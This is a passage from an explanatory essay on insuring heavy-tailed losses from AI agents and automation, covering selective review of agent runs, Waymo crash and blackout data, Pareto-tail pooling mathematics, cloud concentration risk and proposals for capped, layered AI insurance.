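The comparison supports selective review, but the 72% is partly a result of the method. Xu and colleagues used the same formula to choose which runs to review and to estimate how much each run would have lost, so reviewing the runs with the highest estimates was bound to reduce the estimated losses. The losses are hypothetical, with dollar amounts based on public incidents because insurers don't yet have a large record of claims involving agents. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but,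 as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't confirm the amounts.

On a separate set of 5,000 coding runs, the risk score rated a run in which the agent failed its task as riskier than a successful run 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failed task isn't the same as a costly one, but a score this weak will miss many failures.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how heavily the operator weighs the worst cases. Xu and colleagues counted a run as worthwhile if its value exceeded all its costs, including a charge for the average loss in the worst 5%. In the simulated data, adding controls raised the share of worthwhile runs from 51.5% to 67.5% when that charge was at its highest setting. Without the charge, controls lowered the share from 100% to 91.6%, because reviews cost more than they saved on some runs. In the real coding traces, controls had an advantage of only 0.3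 percentage points even at the highest charge.

The method doesn't solve the problem of unbounded losses, because an operator has to cap the losses before using it to decide which runs to review. Xu and colleagues restrict it to agents with a defined kind of task and limited permissions, and by default they cap each claim at $5,000 or 80% of the customer's exposed assets, whichever is larger. They recommend that broader agents wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or public arrangements for the risk.

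### Will rare failures slow adoption?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision team for five years, argued in 2025 that AI agents face a "march of nines". In his experience, each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. If each nine takes two years, an agent that is 99% reliable needs six more years to reach 99.999%. Karpathy expects the same slow progress wherever failure has serious consequences.

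In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns keep adoption in high-stakes work far behind what AI can do in tests, and that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

The early success of coding agents suggests that reliability is not the only thing that matters. These agents often make mistakes, but programmers can run automatic tests and restore an earlier version of a file, so most mistakes are easy to fix. If easy recovery explains that success, operators may adopt AI for high-stakes work as soon as they can cap the losses, even if the failure rate stays the same.

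Costly failures can slow adoption only if companies know about them. In the α = 0.7 example, most companies' first-year records make the agent look profitable, so some will deploy too early. The same heavy tail could make cautious industries adopt AI too slowly and other companies too fast.

People also cause severe failures. If a company has to do the work anyway, it should subtract the losses its staff would cause from those the agent would cause. Suppose the agent that costs $5.05 a task in expected losses replaces staff who make equally severe mistakes twice as often. The staff's expected losses are $10.10 a task, so switching to the agent saves $5.05 a task even though the agent fails the simple rule. To make this comparison, a company would have to record how often its staff delete live data and what that costs. It would also have to allow for common-mode failure, in which many copies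 of an agent fail in the same way at once. Fifty employees rarely make the same mistake in the same minute, but 50 copies of one agent might.

Delaying deployment also means losing the system's benefits in the meantime. AI might even make the tail lighter by helping people respond faster. In the earlier example of corrupted data that spread between databases, an AI monitor that halved the average time to stop the damage would double the tail index from 1.15 to 2.3, making the variance of the losses finite. This is only a calculation, and an agent that spread the damage faster could cancel the gain. Driverless cars provide some real evidence, because researchers can compare them with human drivers.

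### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo has had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, about 180 instead of 1,020. Serious crashes therefore made up about 2% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 6% for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to measure the share precisely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. In this narrow sense, automation seems to have reduced the severity of crashes as well as their number.

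A study by IIHS, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. Its researchers read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The study covers about 50 million miles and includes many minor crashes, which may be why it found a smaller reduction than Waymo did.

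Neither comparison applies to all driving, because Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive. Only Waymo does, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

Supporters of driverless cars see these figures as a reason not to delay deployment. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths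 that human drivers cause. He wants the public to judge the cars by millions of miles of data instead of isolated incidents.

That advice works well for ordinary crashes, which are frequent enough to count and involve only a few vehicles each. It is poor advice for failures that affect a whole fleet, because a single incident may do most of the harm.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve stranded cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

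The cause was a safeguard that could not handle the load. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

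Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 40. If a blackout raises that to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After an hour, 3,000 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait half an hour. On an ordinary day, the same staff would be idle more than half the time, so a manager might well have thought the team was too large.

Waymo's crash figures don't include the stoppage during the blackout, because a stationary car that blocks an ambulance has not crashed. There is also no human baseline, since nobody measured how many emergency vehicles human drivers delayed in the same blackout. The crash comparison is strong evidence about the average trip, but it doesn't cover the kind of failure that could be largest.

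Waymo's cars have so far had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A single faulty update could cancel that benefit. If it reached 1,500 cars and 4% of them crashed seriously before anyone could stop them, it would cause roughly 60 serious crashes. Waymo can reduce that risk by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first, but a staged release does not protect against a blackout, which affects every car in the area at once.

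## Can insurance carry the largest losses?

An operator that cannot rule out a ruinous failure can pay an insurer to bear the loss. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent and limited in size. Losses from the worst AI failures may be neither. AI policies on sale in 2026 pay at most tens of millions of dollars.

### How pooling works

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. Its expected loss is $10,000, but a firm that wants to be 99.9% sure of being able to pay has to hold the full $1 million. If 100 such firms have independent losses and share the cost equally, they need to prepare for five losses a year, or $50,000 per firm. If 10,000 firms share it, they need to prepare for about 132 losses, or $13,200 per firm.

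If each loss has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent losses has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Pooling losses across 10,000 firms therefore makes the standard deviation of each firm's share 100 times smaller. If losses have a Pareto tail with an index α between 1 and 2, their variance is infinite, and the typical error of the average shrinks by a factor of only about n^(1−1/α), which is about five for 10,000 firms at α = 1.2. At α ≤ 1 the mean is infinite too, and Chen and Wang note that the average keeps growing as the pool grows.

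### When sharing makes every firm worse off

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) prove in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that pooling losses can do harm. If firms face independent losses from the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution, pooling them raises every firm's chance of paying more than any given amount above the minimum loss.

Two firms are enough to show this. Let each have a loss of at least $1 million with α = 1, so the chance that a firm's own loss exceeds t million dollars is 1/t. If they split the total equally, integrating over both losses gives each firm a chance of

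1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²)

of paying more than t million. The second term is positive for every t above 1. At $10 million, sharing raises the chance from 10% to 11.5%.

If n firms share losses equally, each pays more than a large amount t mainly when a single loss exceeds n × t. A loss that size is n^α times rarer than one above t, but any of the n firms could have it. Sharing therefore multiplies each firm's chance of paying more than t by about n × n^(−α), or n^(1−α).

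| Firms sharing equally | Chance of a very large bill at α = 1.5, compared with not sharing | The same at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 0.1 times | 4 times |

For example, the failures of the agent from the previous section cost at least $10,000, with α = 0.7. If we ignore its maximum loss for now, one failure in 126 costs more than $10 million. If ten firms each have one such failure and split the total, each firm's chance of paying more than $10 million rises to about 1 in 60. The firm with the disaster pays only a tenth of its cost, but the other nine now pay for a disaster they would otherwise have avoided.

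The theorem requires that the losses have the same distribution and are either independent or related so that a small loss at one firm makes small losses at the others less likely. It holds however cautious the firms are, because anyone who prefers smaller losses is worse off. In the market that Chen and colleagues model, firms may swap whole losses but never divide them. They can still gain by paying an outsider who has no such losses and tolerates more risk. Investors or the state could play that role.

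A policy limit restores the benefit of pooling, because a capped loss has a finite mean and variance. But a high limit restores it only for the largest bills. If ten firms split their losses equally and no loss can exceed $100 million, sharing still makes each firm more likely to pay more than any given amount up to $10 million. Sharing makes bills far above $10 million much rarer, because several firms would have to suffer very large losses at once.

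A lower policy limit also lets an insurer estimate its average claim from fewer past claims, but the loss above the limit remains. If the agent's failures can cost up to $100 million, they cost $505,000 on average, and a policy with a $1 million limit pays $109,000 of that. The operator bears the other 78%, or its customers and creditors do if it goes bankrupt. Unlike the policy limit, which only determines who pays, a technical cap of $1 million would prevent that part of the loss.

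### When many policyholders fail together

Even small losses are hard to insure if they all happen at once. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each had a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If a tenth of that chance comes from a failure at a supplier they all use, each firm's expected loss is still about $10,000. But about once in a thousand years, the insurer owes $10 billion instead of its usual $90 million or so. To survive that year, it needs $1 million for every firm, the same as if the firms had not pooled their risk. Adding customers who use the same supplier only increases the amount it would owe.

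Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, study how an insurer might limit this danger. They simulate an insurer with 5,000 small and medium-sized customers who rely on five cloud providers. Each customer loses a fixed amount per day until its backup plan starts, then a smaller amount per day until the provider recovers, and then an amount that falls steadily to zero as the customer catches up.

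Suppose an outage lasts five days and costs a customer €2,700 a day. The backup plan starts after two days and cuts the daily loss by 60%, and catching up takes two more days. The customer loses €5,400 before the backup starts, €3,240 during the rest of the outage and €1,080 while catching up, for a total of €9,720. Without the backup it would lose €16,200.

In ordinary years, customers' outages are separate events, though outages at different providers can be correlated. In a stress scenario, one provider fails for all its customers at the same time. The insurer chooses how much of its customers' business should depend on each provider by minimising

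½ w′Σw + λ m′w.

Here w lists the exposure to each provider, and Σ describes how much ordinary losses vary and move together. The vector m gives the stress loss per unit of exposure, and λ is the weight the insurer puts on stress losses relative to ordinary volatility. The insurer must also meet a target for expected losses. In this model, a higher target means more profit, because premiums are a fixed multiple of expected losses.

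The numbers are assumptions based largely on a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's. Lopez and Nkameni assume that outages last two days on average, that a fifth of customers have no backup plan that starts in time, and that a working plan removes 50% to 70% of the daily loss. The assumed chance that a provider's failure hits a given customer in a year ranges from 22% to 81%. They describe these figures as scenarios because insurers have seen too few large cloud failures to estimate them.

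The best allocation was never an equal split, and in most versions it gave the largest share to the provider most likely to fail, because that provider's customers paid the highest premiums. As the insurer demanded more profit, it dropped some of the other providers. Raising λ moved business away from providers with severe stress losses. The results also changed when the average outage lasted five days instead of two. An insurer can use the method to see which assumptions matter, but not to find the right mix of real providers.

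The formula also has a weakness as protection against a single failure. It sums the stress losses of all five providers, so if two providers have equally severe failures, moving every customer from one to the other doubles what the insurer could lose in one outage but leaves the stress term unchanged. The formula's first term discourages such concentration, but only because of ordinary volatility. An insurer worried about bankruptcy could add a direct limit on its loss from any one provider.

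Lopez and Nkameni assume that individual losses are not heavy-tailed, partly because policies have limits. Their method therefore addresses dependence between losses only after policy limits have capped the size of each one.

Insurance claims give mixed evidence about how costly incidents involving shared suppliers are. Insurance Journal reports that in 5,500 cyber claims analysed by the broker Willis, attacks through a supplier made up 42% of ransomware claims but only 5% of their cost. In Verizon's claims data, by contrast, incidents involving shared software had a far heavier tail than other incidents. Both findings can be true if most supplier incidents are small and a few are enormous.

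Many policyholders can also incur losses at once without any technical fault. Trout and colleagues warn that one court ruling could make thousands of AI users liable for something insurers had thought lawful. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. A flaw in a widely used AI model may do less damage than the model's market share suggests, since many developers keep a second company's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not when it gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

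### How insurers treat AI losses

In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent cover. A general liability or cyber policy may pay for an agent's mistake because nobody thought to exclude it, so the insurer has charged nothing for the risk. The customer can't rely on the cover, because a court may have to decide whether the policy applies.

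Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, filed optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. US regulators have approved more than 80% of these forms. The standard exclusion applies to any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including chatbots that draft letters and agents that move money.

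A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, either as a separate policy or as an addition to a cyber policy, often with its own lower limit. The separate policies pay up to $50 million for losses from causes such as false statements, leaked data and copyright infringement. The largest companies would need 10 to 100 times that amount. Trout and colleagues describe the separate policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

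Insurers also limit the risk of many simultaneous claims by excluding large outages at the companies that supply AI models. Trout and colleagues support excluding other failures of the underlying model, including false outputs, but admit that such exclusions are hard to apply. When an agent makes a costly mistake, an investigator without detailed logs often can't tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused it. The customer may learn only after the loss whether it is covered.

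Cyber insurance gives some idea of how much of a loss a policy might pay, but the estimates conflict. Willis found that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of average data-breach losses, while Trout and colleagues cite 28% for the average breach at an insured business. Willis studied claims, so it may have missed losses that firms never claimed for, and as a broker it has an interest in showing that insurance pays.

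The average ransomware loss in Willis's data was $5.3 million, which a $50 million policy could cover in full. The largest loss was more than $500 million, so the same policy would pay less than a tenth of it.

### A proposal for an AI insurance system

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues published a plan for insurers to offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. They argue that this will require insurers to share incident data, model catastrophes, agree on policy wording and test customers' systems repeatedly. If insurers do little to control the largest losses, they will have to hold much more capital because of heavy tails, and cover will become unaffordable.

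For example, suppose two insurers each expect to pay $5 million a year in claims, and investors want a 10% annual return on the capital they put at risk. In a very bad year, the first insurer's claims would be $10 million, so it holds $5 million in extra capital and has to charge $5.5 million in premiums. The second insurer's claims could reach $105 million in such a year, so it holds $100 million in extra capital and has to charge $15 million. Its customers pay nearly three times as much for the same expected loss.

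The plan relies on standards and audits to reduce this cost. An insurer uses a standard to decide which safeguards to check, and an auditor confirms that the customer has them. If the customer later drops a required safeguard, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. Of the four existing standards and frameworks that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in quarterly tests. Trout's employer maintains AIUC-1, a conflict of interest that their report discloses.

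Insurers have helped make technology safer before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and building codes later came to require certified products. After malpractice premiums for US anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling claims and using them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted these practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Better equipment and training would have produced some of that improvement without insurers.

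Anaesthetists also had years to learn from their claims, whereas Trout and colleagues expect data on AI incidents to go out of date within months. They therefore want insurers to base prices partly on tests of each customer's system. Such tests can reveal common faults and missing safeguards, but they are much less useful for assessing failures too rare to appear in a test, which may account for most of the expected loss.

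For catastrophes, the plan adds several layers of funding. AI developers would jointly own an insurer that covers them all, and investors would buy catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Governments would cover the remaining losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that.

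An insurer owned by a few AI developers would be a very small pool. If their losses had infinite means, the theorem above suggests that sharing them could make each developer more likely to face a large bill. The owners would gain mainly by inspecting one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up an inspection body backed by an insurer they owned together. Serious incidents have since declined sharply.

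### Nuclear liability

The US Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers, which Trout and colleagues propose as a model for AI:

- private insurers pay about the first $500 million;
- all the reactor owners together pay about the next $13 billion, whoever caused the accident;
- the government stands behind the rest.

The third layer is less certain than the first two. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but sets no money aside. After a $100 billion accident, the first two layers would pay about $13.5 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

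Nuclear accidents are a good comparison for AI because their losses also seem to have a very heavy tail. Chen and colleagues list published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7. The law limits what private insurers and reactor owners pay, so insurers can take part and owners can share losses. The state carries the part of the tail that makes the mean infinite. It can do this because it can tax and borrow, not because it has a better estimate of the expected loss.

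Nuclear insurers estimated the frequency of accidents surprisingly well. By the 1970s, they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude. But nuclear insurers had fewer and more stable systems to assess than AI insurers do. A country has a limited number of licensed reactors, and each stays in one place for decades, whereas an AI developer can release a new model to millions of users within a day.

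### Objections and replies

Capped cover leaves the largest losses with victims or taxpayers, so a company that keeps the profits may deploy a dangerous system. Defenders of the cap can reply that one catastrophe could bankrupt an insurer that offered unlimited cover, leaving all its customers uninsured. They can also argue that taxpayers already carry this risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and stopped building projects until the US government stepped in. A government that charges for its protection in advance at least gives companies a reason to reduce the risk.

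The price may still be wrong. In one survey, almost half of respondents from the Lloyd's market, nearly all of them underwriters, believed that their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can test systems directly instead of waiting for years of claims, and that nuclear insurers estimated accident rates well with very little data. But those estimates were of how often accidents happen, and an insurer that gets the frequency right but puts the average loss at a tenth of its true value will charge a tenth of what it should.

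Premiums also give companies less reason to prevent the worst failures than the total harm would justify. Suppose a safeguard lowers the agent's maximum loss from $100 million to $10 million. With α = 0.7, this cuts the average loss per failure by $264,000, which is more than half. An insurer with a $1 million limit pays the same for a $10 million failure as for a $100 million one, so it saves nothing and has no financial reason to offer a discount for the safeguard. Whoever carries the losses above the limit, including the state, would have to require the safeguard or pay for it.

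Money also cannot compensate people for some harms. A payment doesn't restore a life, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Trout and colleagues accept this but argue that covering smaller failures with the same causes may help control the risk of these harms. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of their co-authors, has proposed making companies pay punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that they risked a catastrophe nobody could pay for. Companies would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe. But courts could award these damages only for accidents they heard about, and companies have reasons to conceal accidents. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents.
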